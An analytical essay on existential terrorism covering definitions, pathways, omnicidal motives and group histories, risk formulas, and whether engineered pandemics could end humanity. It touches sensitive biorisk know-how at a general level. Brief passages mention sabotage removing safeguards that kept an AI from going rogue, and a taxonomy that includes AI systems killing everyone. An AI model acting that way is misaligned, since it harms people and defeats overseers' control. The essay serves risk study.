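# Terrorism as a category in global catastrophic and existential risk policy

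## What existential terrorism means

Existential terrorism is violence by a non-state group or an individual that might, intentionally or not, cause human extinction or the global collapse of civilisation. The phrase joins two fields of study that have had little contact. Scholars of terrorism mostly study attacks that kill a few people, and occasionally hundreds or thousands. Scholars of existential risk study threats to the whole species. They usually classify these by hazard, such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and seldom list terrorism separately. The main attempt to fill this gap is *Existential Terrorism* (2023) by Zachary Kallenborn, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, and Gary Ackerman, of the University at Albany. They concluded that governments should at least consider such attacks in their long-term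 policy. The term covers more than its name suggests, and whether terrorism deserves its own place in that policy depends a good deal on what is included.

### The terms it builds on

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. There is no precise lower threshold, but the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population, indicates the scale. Existential risk is a narrower category. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) gives the usual scholarly definition: a threat of the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Permanence is the most important part of this definition, because an existential catastrophe would allow no recovery of the kind that followed the 1918 pandemic.

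The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), although the idea goes back to the end of the Second World War, when self-annihilation first became a real possibility. The same article noted how little had been written about who would destroy the world if they had the means. Torres (2016) had made this complaint a few months earlier in *Agential Risks*, which said that researchers had catalogued dangerous technologies while neglecting the agents who might use them. It argued that a powerful technology threatens the species only when coupled with an agent who might misuse it, through "error or terror".

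Terrorism has no agreed definition. In *Defining Terrorism*, Lucić, Bilandžić and Pandžić (2026) collected 470 definitions from scholars, governments and intergovernmental bodies, and coded each for 33 possible elements. Violence or force appears in 78.1 per cent of them, a political aim in 70.0 per cent and fear or terror in 51.5 per cent. They used the most stable elements to define terrorism as the organised use or threat of violence to spread fear intentionally, for political objectives, through the reactions and psychological effects that the attackers anticipate. This definition is adequate for ordinary terrorism but fits existential terrorism badly.

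### From Tokyo to extinction

Even a terrorist attack far deadlier than any so far would fall well short of human extinction. On 20 March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader hoped to set off an apocalyptic war, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000, more than two hundred times as many. No terrorist has ever exploded a nuclear weapon, but in *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, a short version of their paper published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Kallenborn and Ackerman imagine a single bomb flattening Manhattan and killing millions. If it killed two million, the toll would be nearly 700 times that of 9/11, but more than 99.9 per cent of the world's roughly 8 billion people would still be alive. Extinction would take about 4,000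 times as many deaths.

So the last step is by far the largest, even without counting the future generations that extinction would prevent. A government prepared for a repeat of the deadliest terrorist attack in history is prepared for an attack two to three million times smaller than one that killed everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman reasonably infer that an existential attack would involve different capabilities and motives from most terrorism, and that the historical record of bombings is a poor guide to it.

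### What the definition covers

Kallenborn and Ackerman's simplest definition of existential terrorism is action by a terrorist actor, meaning a non-state group or even one person, that intentionally or unintentionally might result in existential harm to humanity. Existential harm here means extinction, a global collapse of civilisation, or something practically equivalent to either. This is broader than the standard notion of existential risk in that it includes a collapse from which people eventually recover, which is usually classed as a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Some scholars also count a permanent totalitarian world order, under which humanity survives without a future worth having. Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss that case separately because not everyone in the field accepts it.

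The more important words are "might" and "unintentionally". Earlier, the same paper describes existential terrorists as people who *aim* at extinction or collapse. Interviewed by Stone (2023) in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, Ackerman defined existential terrorism more narrowly still, as terrorism that brings about human extinction or comes close to doing so. His definition excludes an attack like 9/11, whereas the broader one, with "might" and "unintentionally", could include any bombing that sets off a sufficiently dangerous chain of reactions, whatever the bombers wanted. The paper's framework needs the broader definition because one of its pathways consists entirely of unintended effects, so doomsday cults are only part of the category.

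Existential terrorism is related to two older categories: mass-casualty terrorism, named for the number of dead, and CBRN terrorism, named for its chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most security agencies regard CBRN terrorism as a worst case, and Feltes (2021) notes that it has traditionally been described as a "high impact – low probability" threat. Existential terrorism differs from both because it depends on what might happen to humanity afterwards. A terrorist nuclear explosion in New York would belong to both older categories, yet Kallenborn and Ackerman do not regard it as globally existential, except perhaps as a third- or fourth-order consequence. Conversely, sabotaging the last defence against an approaching disaster could be existential terrorism even if the attacker used no CBRN weapon and killed nobody directly.

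The categories therefore overlap but do not always occur together, and existential terrorism is not just the deadliest form of mass-casualty terrorism. Aum had apocalyptic aims and used a chemical weapon in the Tokyo attack, but it killed fewer people than many groups with modest political demands have killed with ordinary explosives. The older categories are still relevant to existential terrorism because biological and nuclear weapons at least have the potential to cause existential harm, and any extreme attack could distract governments from other dangers.

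### A message with no audience

On a common view, terrorists kill some people to frighten or persuade others. If so, killing everyone cannot be terrorism, because nobody would be left to receive the message. Kallenborn and Ackerman raise this objection to their own argument at the outset.

How much it matters depends on how many definitions require an audience. Lucić and colleagues found publicity or an audience in 113 of 470 definitions, or 24.0 per cent. The share rises to 39.4 per cent among definitions from organisations such as governments, which are the ones officials have to work with. Lucić and colleagues leave the element out of their own definition, arguing that some attackers do not seek attention and that publicity is often a result of terrorism rather than part of its essence.

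Removing publicity from the definition of terrorism probably doesn't make it fit attacks meant to kill everyone. Half of the definitions include fear, which requires survivors to feel it. More than a quarter distinguish the victims of an attack from the people the attackers want to influence, but in an attack on all of humanity these are the same people. A political aim ordinarily assumes that some political order will exist afterwards. Even without publicity, the definition by Lucić and colleagues has terrorists working through the reactions they anticipate, and someone who wants everybody dead anticipates none. These problems are most serious for attackers who want literal extinction. A sect that expects its own members to survive and rule what is left has a political objective in the ordinary sense, however deranged.

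The Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland maintain, uses a broader definition. Under START's *Data Collection Methodology*, an incident must be an intentional act or threat of violence by a non-state actor and must meet at least two of three criteria: (1) it has a political, economic, religious or social goal; (2) there is evidence of an intention to coerce, intimidate or convey a message to an audience beyond the immediate victims; (3) it falls outside the precepts of international humanitarian law. A sect's attempt to end the world for religious reasons would meet the first and third criteria even if it conveyed no message. An attack by a lone misanthrope with no goal beyond killing would meet only the third, so it would not qualify.

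Kallenborn and Ackerman first answer the objection by arguing that the perpetrator need only intend to send a message, whether or not anyone receives it, and that the intended recipient might be God, nature, a later species on Earth or an alien race. The database's practice gives some support to this emphasis on intention, since START treats the message criterion as met if any of the planners or decision-makers meant to coerce, intimidate or publicise. But START can hardly have had extraterrestrials in mind when it referred to a "larger audience", and the argument is ingenious but not very convincing. They argue more persuasively that an attacker who wants to provoke others into acting, as Aum wanted to provoke a war, does send a message to living people, even if a tacit one. However, this covers only attacks that work through other people's responses.

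The authors avoid the problem by including "any extremist violence by any non-state actor", even where the strict term would be mass murder. They think it would be wrong to ignore the most extreme possibilities of non-state violence merely because these don't meet the requirement that terrorism convey a message.

Kallenborn and Ackerman's usage stretches "terrorism" almost to "any non-state violence". The word "extremist" still narrows the category, and the requirement of possible existential harm excludes ordinary crime. But motive, which most definitions treat as central, has largely dropped out, and the main criterion is that the perpetrator is not a state. Only 15 of the 470 definitions in Lucić and colleagues mention that criterion explicitly, though many more presumably take it for granted, and those researchers themselves hold that states can commit terrorism. The broader usage matters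 little for estimating risk, since a pathogen spreads in the same way whatever its maker believed. "Existential violence by non-state actors" would be a more accurate, if clumsier, name for what Kallenborn and Ackerman study.

A loose label does more harm when an agency uses it to decide whom to investigate, and American law enforcement is now conducting something like a test of this. In 2025 the FBI introduced the category of "nihilistic violent extremism" for people whose political, social or religious goals derive mainly from hatred of society and a wish to cause its collapse. That September its director, Kash Patel, told a Senate committee that the category made up a large part of the bureau's 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations, PolitiFact reported. There is real pressure for such a category, because EICTP's *Between Terror and Amok* (2025) describes terrorist attacks and non-political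 rampages in Europe and the United States as increasingly hard to tell apart.

Clifford (2026), in *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing*, objects that a true nihilist has no values from which political goals could come, and that the label lumps together people who have little in common beyond the online spaces they share. Some are neo-Nazis who want society to collapse so they can build on the ruins. Others run sexual extortion rings and have no cause. Clifford argues that the confusion crowds out the tracking of other domestic threats, and reports seeing members of the rings boast of their new status as a terrorist threat. The criticism applies only in part to existential terrorism, which groups people by the harm they might do rather than the online spaces they share. That category still combines very different cases, since an apocalyptic sect, a lone misanthrope and a bomber who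 causes a global crisis by accident would call for very different kinds of police work.

### Three pathways

Kallenborn and Ackerman classify existential terrorism by how an attack leads to existential harm. One type is the existential attack, which is meant to cause existential harm itself, either directly or by provoking others. A far-fetched example is a group taking over a space agency's system for deflecting asteroids and steering a harmless asteroid into the Earth. Among existing weapons, Kallenborn and Ackerman think biological ones are the only kind that terrorists could even plausibly make and use alone on such a scale. They consider the most likely indirect attack to be one that tricks nuclear-armed states into war.

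Suppose instead that an asteroid is already on its way, and a sympathiser inside the agency sabotages the mission to deflect it. This is an existential spoiler, an attack that stops a protective measure from working so that a separate danger does the harm. The authors note the paradox that a terrorist could kill all of humanity this way without directly harming anyone. Spoilers can also remove a safeguard, which is any technical, physical or institutional measure that keeps a dangerous technology from causing harm. In the interview with Stone, Ackerman gives the example of removing safeguards that had prevented an AI system from going rogue.

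The remaining pathway, systemic harm, is an unintended rise in existential risk that comes mostly from the reaction to an attack. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative version, which continues the story of the bomb in Manhattan, the United States puts everything into rebuilding and revenge, and cuts NASA's budget. A few years later, in 2052, astronomers find a large asteroid approaching and no country is ready.

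A spoiler differs from systemic harm in that the attackers intend to obstruct a protective measure, though they need not wish to end humanity. In the paper's example, ethnonationalists wreck a peace deal between two nuclear powers because they dislike its terms. Their attack is a spoiler even if they would be horrified by the war that followed.

### Why easy attacks need rare circumstances

To compare the pathways, Kallenborn and Ackerman adapt a standard risk analysis formula that combines the likelihood of an attack, determined by motivation and capability, with vulnerability. They rate each pathway on how much capability and existential motivation it requires, and on how far it depends on contingency, meaning circumstances outside the attackers' control. Because each of these is an obstacle, a higher rating means the pathway is less likely, unlike in most risk scores.

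An existential attack requires, almost by definition, attackers who want humanity gone. It also requires technical skill and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation or even a state-sponsored one. The motive is rare because most terrorists "have constituencies and things they want to achieve", as Kallenborn put it in George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023).

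Spoilers have a plausible motive only in some cases. Radical environmentalists might have reasons to sabotage a project to cool the climate artificially, but hardly any political cause gives people a reason to stop an asteroid from being deflected. Systemic harm requires no existential motive. Modest capabilities might be enough for either kind of attack, but it leads to catastrophe only in the right circumstances.

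Capability and contingency tend to trade off because attackers need less destructive force of their own when circumstances supply it. Attackers who rely on no outside danger must supply all the force themselves, and only very advanced technology could put that much in the hands of a few people. Attackers who exploit an outside danger, such as an asteroid or the arsenals of rival states, need very little force of their own, but they need the asteroid or a crisis between those states to be there. The authors contrast a crude assassination that happens to ignite a war between great powers, which takes little skill and a great deal of luck, with the detonation of a nuclear weapon, which takes much more skill and depends less on circumstance.

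This is only a tendency. Steering an asteroid into the Earth would take both extraordinary knowledge and a long run of favourable circumstances, as the authors admit, and such scenarios are too improbable to worry about. The alarming case would be an attack that needed little of either. Nobody has yet found one, which is some evidence that none exists. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because people can only ask whether such an attack exists in a world where it has not happened.

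Multiplying the small probabilities of motive, means and circumstances as if they were independent could understate the risk of catastrophe, because circumstances can create motives. In the spoiler scenario that the authors wrote for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, the leader of a spiritual group starts planning only after weeks of news coverage have convinced him that a higher power sent the asteroid. The rare moment when sabotage could be fatal might therefore also be the moment when somebody is most likely to attempt it.

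### The conclusion and its standing

Kallenborn and Ackerman judge the chance that terrorists will do existential harm to be "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term", but they consider it "theoretically possible" that terrorists could deliberately destroy humanity. Ackerman told Stone that spoilers were much more plausible than direct attacks, and that the subject was not something to worry much about at the moment.

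Their paper appeared online in August 2023 and in the December issue of the European Journal of Risk Regulation, as part of a special issue on long-term risks and future generations. It reads as a first survey. They call their ratings preliminary, leave a detailed risk assessment to future research, and expect the capability requirements especially to change over time. Direct evidence is unavailable because a successful case would leave nobody to study it. Researchers are left with what the paper calls crude proxies, such as known vulnerabilities and the record of failed attempts, and the failures may differ from a success in the respects that matter. Ackerman, whose research mostly relies much more on data, described the paper to Stone as "largely a thought experiment".

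They still saw two reasons to ask whether a handful of people could end humanity, both of which hold even if the threat is small. The question puts an upper bound on the harm that small groups can do, and Ackerman added that thinking through the most extreme cases helps analysts judge the likelihood of less extreme ones.

The policy conclusion is easier to challenge. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that governments should consider existential terrorism because the consequences are so great that even an extremely low probability deserves attention, but they do not estimate that probability. "Extremely low" could describe a chance of one in a thousand over the coming century or one in a billion. At today's population, the first amounts to about eight million expected deaths and the second to about eight.

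## Who would want to end humanity

The doubt about that probability is partly technical, but it also concerns motive, because very few of the groups that governments call terrorist want humanity to end. Torres (2016) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that nationalists, separatists, Marxists and most other political militants have goals that require people to survive. Human extinction would have defeated the Irish Republican Army's aim of taking back Northern Ireland, for example. The same is largely true of states. North Korea's leaders may want to dominate the world, but a nuclear winter would starve the people they already rule.

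This argument covers only deliberate extinction, since a group with an ordinary cause can still bring about extinction without wanting it. It also assumes that outsiders can tell what a group wants. In *Agential Risks*, published in August 2016, Torres listed the Islamic State among movements that had advocated something close to omnicide, the killing of everyone, because its followers awaited a final battle in the Syrian town of Dabiq. By December, in the Bulletin, the Islamic State appeared instead as an example of a group that world-destroying weapons would not suit, because it wanted Muslim control of the Middle East. Both descriptions are partly true, but the second fits the group's conduct better, since it collected taxes and ran courts. Apocalyptic talk helps to recruit and keep members, so on its own it is weak evidence that a group plans to kill everyone.

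*Agential Risks* also set a stricter test. Anyone who means to cause extinction must want everyone else dead and place no value on their own survival. Torres found many groups with one of these traits but no notable group with both.

Kallenborn and Ackerman proposed three ideologies that might lead a group to seek human extinction: the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one, extreme environmentalism, and a strong form of negative utilitarianism. Real groups have held the first two, but hardly any of those groups wanted to end humanity.

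### Destroying the world to remake it

Kallenborn and Ackerman call the first ideology "cathartic utopianism". It can come from extreme readings of most major religions, from new religious movements, and from groups that expect salvation from aliens. They regard only activist believers, who think they must bring about the destruction themselves, as dangerous, while passive believers prepare and wait for it.

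Aum Shinrikyo was plainly activist. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, expected to emerge from the catastrophe as a new Christ. But Aum also expected survivors. Torres, drawing on the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, reports that the cult foresaw a third world war that people with "great karma" and those under Aum's protection would survive. Tucker (1999), in *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism*, lists worldly motives alongside the prophecy, including getting rid of rivals, stopping a court ruling and taking over the Japanese government. Juergensmeyer interviewed members after the Tokyo attack, some of them in prison, and concluded that they had hoped to help rebuild the world and hold power in Japan.

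Aum Shinrikyo is a poor choice as the standard example of a group seeking human extinction. It had larger chemical and biological weapons programmes than any other terrorist group, but it wanted a war, or at least wanted its prophecy of one to come true, and it wanted to survive that war.

Heaven's Gate fits even less well. Its founders, Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles, taught that aliens had seeded human life and would return to collect the most spiritually advanced, and that the Earth was about to be "recycled". In March 1997, 39 members killed themselves in the belief that a spacecraft trailing the comet Hale-Bopp would take them aboard. The group wanted only its own members' deaths and attacked nobody else. Kallenborn and Ackerman name it alongside Aum, but by their own distinction it belongs with the passive believers, who leave the destruction to someone else. Aum's leaders were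 ready to kill outsiders but expected to live. An extinction attack would need people ready both to kill outsiders and to die themselves, as the members of Heaven's Gate did.

### Extinction for the planet's sake

Aum saw mass death as a stage on the way to something else, but in the most extreme environmentalism it can be the goal itself. The reasoning starts from deep ecology, the view that humans have no special moral standing and that other species, and even landscapes, have intrinsic value. Most people who hold such views are peaceful. A few conclude that the biosphere would be better off if humans disappeared, and a very few of those have said that someone should make that happen.

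The Gaia Liberation Front called for human extinction with no chosen survivors. Its manifesto describes humanity as an alien species and a cancer. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church of Euthanasia Timeline* calls the group "amorphous" and notes that it proposed engineered viruses to eradicate the human population. The Front has no known attacks and may never have been much more than a manifesto. The better-known Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, founded in 1991, also hopes for human extinction, but it asks people only to stop having children and rejects coercion.

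In 1972, the Chicago group RISE began acting on a plan to kill most of humanity with disease to save nature, and then start the species again with a select few. According to Tucker, its members were college students influenced by radical environmentalism and the drug culture of the 1960s. The journalist Koerner quotes a case study in which one founder envisaged a group of eight couples. The authorities discovered RISE's microbial cultures before any attack took place, and the two main plotters fled to Cuba.

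RISE therefore wanted mass death with survivors, as Aum did, but for environmental reasons. Sixteen people are very few to restart a species, so killing everyone else might still have led to extinction. But the plan to repopulate also limited the choice of method, as Kallenborn and Ackerman point out, because the survivors would need a planet they could live on. Tucker records that the plotters first targeted the whole world and ended up targeting only the residents of five states around Chicago. Either they had lost some of their conviction or they had recognized the limits of what they could do. Because they scaled back so quickly for practical reasons, their motive is less frightening than their manifesto suggests.

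Few terrorist groups have wanted to end humanity. Of the seven bioterrorism episodes that Tucker compares, two probably never happened, and only RISE aimed to kill most of humanity. In another, a religious commune in Oregon tried to win a county election by making voters ill.

Several people discussed in this literature wanted something less than extinction. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself at the press of a button if it meant that millions would die. Ted Kaczynski, the American who posted bombs to scientists and businesspeople, wanted to bring down industrial civilisation, and the deaths this would cause were not his purpose. Kallenborn and Ackerman's definition includes Kaczynski because it counts a global collapse as existential harm. Torres notes that someone who wants people to go back to living off the land has no use for a weapon that would ruin the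 land, whereas someone who wants nobody left might choose such a weapon.

### The benevolent world-exploder

Negative utilitarianism holds that we should reduce suffering as much as possible, whereas ordinary utilitarianism also counts happiness. In the strong version, no amount of happiness can make up for suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that, under negative utilitarianism, a ruler with a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly would apparently have a duty to use it, because people who do not exist cannot suffer. Smart called this ruler the "benevolent world-exploder" and meant the example as an objection to the theory.

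Negative utilitarianism has a weakness as a motive for terrorism. Smart's argument assumes a weapon that kills everyone instantly, painlessly and with certainty, and no such weapon exists. A pandemic would cause enormous suffering, and if it killed only most people, the survivors would be left grieving. A consistent negative utilitarian should therefore oppose any attack that might only partly succeed. Torres similarly argues that such a person would prefer a weapon with all-or-nothing effects, and suggests self-replicating nanobots, which do not exist. Human extinction would also leave behind every other animal that can feel pain. The theory recommends omnicide only under conditions that nobody can meet, though an unstable person might not follow the argument that far.

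In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no non-state group that had adopted the view as its platform. The nearest case since then came in May 2025, when a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal prosecutors later charged a second man with supplying chemicals for the bomb. The bomber's views were close to "efilism", an online creed that regards life itself as a harm because living things suffer. Efilism resembles a crude form of Smart's problem, and the bombing shows that the idea can move somebody to violence. But he used a conventional bomb against a target that symbolised birth, and the attack was not an attempt to end humanity, whatever he thought should happen to it.

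### Motives without a movement

The Palm Springs bomber belongs as much to another type, which Torres calls idiosyncratic actors. These are individuals whose private grievances or delusions might lead them to act against the whole world. Torres thinks this type may have the most potential members, and that the two teenagers who killed thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed a "doomsday button" if they had had one. Torres reaches a similar conclusion about whether James Lee, who wanted people to stop having babies and took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington in 2010, would have pressed a button that sterilised everyone.

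Nobody can check these answers. The button is also a misleading test because pressing it takes no effort, so even someone who wanted to destroy the world only in the worst minute of their life could do it. A real attempt would take months or years of work, and the person would have to keep wanting it throughout. Lee's demands, which included new television programmes, suggest that he still hoped to change people's minds.

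*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies hypothetical AI disasters by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who: states, institutions, individuals or the AI system itself. The fifth category is unintentional omnicide, and a scenario that fits several categories goes into the first that applies. The taxonomy counts omnicide as intentional if somebody meant to kill somebody, even if nobody meant to kill everyone. For example, if two governments' automated drone fleets escalate a border clash until almost everybody is dead, that is intentional omnicide by states. The individuals' category is the only one in which human beings set out to kill everyone.

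Critch and Tsimerman give these individuals four possible motives. Some want justice for unforgivable wrongs such as genocide or environmental damage, which roughly matches extreme environmentalism. Some want to end human unhappiness, which roughly matches negative utilitarianism. Others want a fresh start in which AI replaces a flawed humanity. This is cathartic utopianism with machines as the chosen survivors. Aum and RISE were less than omnicidal because they needed some humans to inherit the Earth, but these believers do not. The rest want to feel ultimate power over other people, which requires no ideology. These motives come from an invented story in which people first compete to commit atrocities in simulated worlds, so they are possibilities, with no evidence of how common they are.

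The FBI's nihilistic violent extremism cases are too varied to show how many people want everyone dead, and nobody appears to have estimated the number.

### Eight billion people

Without a count of people who want to end humanity, writers on the subject usually argue from the size of the world's population. Kallenborn and Ackerman think that among roughly 8 billion people, many of them suffering from trauma, delusions or despair, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that humanity should be exterminated. They cite the astronomer Martin Rees's worry that if millions of people could independently trigger a doomsday machine, one irrational act could kill everyone.

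A large world population doesn't by itself make it likely that someone wants to end humanity. If one person in a million has the wish, about 8,000 people have it, but if the share is one in a hundred billion, there is only about an 8 per cent chance that even one such person exists. The argument from population size therefore assumes that the share isn't extremely small. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto and a few similar texts are reason enough to grant that somebody has held the wish at some time, but we can't infer from them how many people would act on it.

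Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that wanting to end humanity is not enough, because a lone individual would find existential harm much harder to cause than a group would. People often join terrorist groups for reasons unrelated to doctrine, such as family loyalty, romance or thrill-seeking, but few would help end humanity for those reasons. The members would usually need to share an ideology that calls for extinction, and such ideologies are far rarer than individuals with strange ideas.

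Arithmetic supports the reply up to a point. If one person in a million wants to end humanity, the chance that five people picked at random all want to is one in a million to the fifth power, or one in 10<sup>30</sup>. But groups do not form at random, because people with rare convictions look for each other, and the internet has made this much easier. A leader can also hide the real aim from followers, which may be why Kallenborn and Ackerman say only "in most cases". The reply is strong as long as the task needs a team that understands what it is doing, but anything that lets one person do the team's work weakens it.

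### The apocalyptic residual

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the people in the large-numbers argument the "apocalyptic residual" and defines them as those who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Threats of punishment do not deter them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, but offers no data for the figure.

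The residual includes people who do not want extinction. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a halving of global output that lasts more than a decade. The one-in-a-million figure comes from a scenario in which individuals can easily destroy a city. Their motives could include revenge, curiosity about what would happen, and extortion, which requires that some people survive to pay.

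What matters is how far the residual overlaps with the people who have the means. Suppose that N people have them, and that each has the same small chance p of using them successfully in any one year, whatever the others do. The chance that a given person does nothing in a given year is 1 − p. The chance that nobody does anything for T years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself NT times, which for small p is very close to exp(−NpT). The risk of at least one successful attack is therefore

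1 − exp(−NpT).

With N = 1,000, p = one in a million and T = 100 years, NpT is 0.1 and the risk is about 9.5 per cent. Each person in this example is almost perfectly safe, with a chance of only one in 10,000 of acting in a whole century. Over the same hundred years, other values give:

| People with the means | p = 1 in a billion | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 9.5% |
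| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 180,000 | 1.8% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same kind of calculation applies to accidents. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is over 99 per cent.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses essentially the same model to explore why no alien civilisations have contacted us. Sotos, a physician in the California National Guard, calculates the median survival time as about 0.7/(N × p). For 1,000 people, each with an annual probability of one in a million, this is roughly 700 years. If the number of people with the means grows by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

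Sotos estimated N by counting the people who wrote scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. There were more than 1.5 million, of whom almost 180,000 had written at least five. This is a very generous estimate of how many people could use a future civilisation-ending technique, and Sotos concedes that far fewer people engineer organisms. In a more restrained example, new inventions give 10,000 people the means to end civilisation, and each has a one in 10 million chance of doing so each year. The risk then reaches 1 per cent within ten years.

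Sotos's figures cover more than terrorism. In the model, p is the yearly chance that an actor triggers the technology for any reason, including folly, incompetence and bad design, and N, the number of actors, includes states. Sotos puts N at about two for the present, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For the median survival time to reach 1,000 years, each leader's yearly chance must be no more than about one in 2,900. Two leaders at that level pose the same total risk as about 700 private individuals at one in a million each.

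Both versions assume that people act independently, that N and p stay constant, and that the first use always succeeds and ends civilisation. Independence is doubtful, since one spectacular attack can inspire imitators and one popular creed can raise p for thousands of people at once. Treating everyone as average is also a problem. Sotos notes that if even one person acquires the skill specifically to end civilisation, that person's p is one and the median survival time drops to zero. Sotos also believes that any spread of values around the same average makes survival less likely. This is right when people differ from one another, but uncertainty about the average makes survival more likely. If a million people have the means and p is known to be one in a million, they are almost certain to destroy civilisation within the century. If p is equally likely to be two in a million or zero, the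 average is the same but the risk is only 50 per cent.

Having fewer such people would lower the risk, but perhaps not by much. In the formula, halving p cuts the risk from 9.5 per cent to 4.9 per cent. Bostrom expects that halving the residual would remove only perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the risk, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. It might take one or thousands. If the uncertainty spans several powers of ten, halving the number of willing people matters only in the narrow range of cases where there had been just enough of them. If a single attacker is enough and 8,000 candidates have the means, removing 4,000 changes almost nothing.

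Bostrom's figure cannot be used directly as p in the formula, because "one person in a million" describes a share of the population, while p is a chance per year. Suppose that 1,000 posts give their holders the means, that each holder stays for twenty years, and that one person in a million would use them. Over a century 5,000 people hold those posts, and the chance that at least one of them belongs to the residual is about 0.5 per cent. Treating one in a million as a yearly chance would give about 9.5 per cent. Both calculations count only people who already have the means. There may currently be no private individuals with the means to cause outright extinction, in which case the formula gives a risk of zero however many would like to try.

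## Whether a small group could cause extinction

Probably nobody outside government can cause extinction today. The case for worrying that this will change rests almost entirely on biology, because a contagious disease can keep spreading without further money or skill from the people who released it.

### Why biology is the exception

Most weapons kill roughly in proportion to the material and work the attacker puts into them. Killing ten times as many people with explosives or nerve agent takes about ten times the material, which the attacker has to make, move and release near ten times as many victims. A single nuclear weapon is far more destructive, but Kallenborn and Ackerman see no plausible way for a terrorist group to get enough of them to threaten human survival. Living organisms are an exception because they reproduce, and contagious ones also spread from person to person without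 further work by the attacker. If every infected person infects two others, thirty-three doublings are enough in theory to exceed the world's population.

Most of the biological weapons that terrorists have tried do not spread readily from person to person. Anthrax hardly ever spreads this way, and botulinum toxin never does, so an attack with either harms only the people it reaches directly. The letters that killed five Americans in 2001 contained anthrax, and Aum Shinrikyo's biologists worked mainly on anthrax and botulinum. The history of bioterrorism therefore includes almost no attempts to use a contagious weapon, which is the kind that matters for extinction.

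### From a deadly outbreak to extinction

A real epidemic stops well short of thirty-three doublings because it runs out of people to infect. In the simplest textbook model, everyone mixes freely with everyone else and nobody takes precautions. The share s of the population that never catches the disease then satisfies

s = exp(−R(1 − s)),

where R is the number of people whom each case infects at the start. About 20 per cent escape when R is 2, 6 per cent when R is 3 and 0.7 per cent when R is 5. Even 0.7 per cent of humanity is about 56 million people, and that is in a world where nobody stays at home, closes a border or develops a vaccine.

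The disease would also have to kill nearly everyone who caught it. If it infected every human being and killed 99 per cent of them, 80 million people would survive. If it killed 99.99 per cent, 800,000 would survive, scattered and in desperate trouble but probably enough for the species to continue. Remote islands, ships at sea, people with unusual immune systems, and government responses give real populations further protection.

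History offers some evidence that a pandemic would leave survivors. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. Smallpox killed an estimated five to eight million Aztecs soon after the Spanish arrived, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. The Aztecs had no immunity or vaccine and were at war, yet their descendants still live in Mexico. However, disease can drive a species to extinction. Biologists blame a fungal disease for the presumed extinction of about 90 amphibian species, though many of those lived in a few streams or on a single mountain, and humans live almost everywhere.

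All these examples come from nature, but the fear concerns engineered organisms. Kallenborn and Ackerman think traditional microbiology is unlikely to produce a disease that could overcome the barriers. They worry that modern genetic techniques might, perhaps by removing the usual trade-off between how deadly a disease is and how well it spreads. They report that experts disagree. Some stress how little anyone understands about how genes interact. But the US National Academies, which identified bottlenecks in modifying pathogens, expected that most of them could be overcome in time.

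Synthetic biology techniques are getting easier to use. Student teams at iGEM, an annual competition in the field, now do work that a few years earlier required experienced staff in advanced laboratories. In 2017 scientists built horsepox, a relative of smallpox that is harmless to humans, from made-to-order DNA that cost about $100,000. But those scientists were experts copying an existing virus. Someone trying to cause human extinction would probably have to create a new pathogen, and could not find out whether it worked as intended without testing it on people.

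The collapse of civilisation, which Kallenborn and Ackerman also count as existential harm, would take fewer deaths than extinction. A pandemic that killed a third of the world's workers might stop power stations, farms and hospitals, and the survivors would then face famine as well as disease. Nobody knows how many deaths a modern economy could withstand before collapsing, or how likely a collapse would be to end in extinction.

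### What Aum's money bought

Aum is the best evidence of what a determined group can do. US Senate investigators put its assets at more than $1 billion in 1995, and it had roughly 10,000 members in Japan, some with advanced scientific training. Richard Danzig and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, interviewed several former Aum leaders, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011).

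They judged Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme a failure. Seiichi Endo, who had done graduate work in virology, ran it for several years. The cult several times released what its members believed were botulinum toxin and anthrax, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Its anthrax was an animal vaccine strain that doesn't cause the disease. Members also travelled to Zaire in 1992, possibly to look for the Ebola virus, and as far as anyone knows came back without it.

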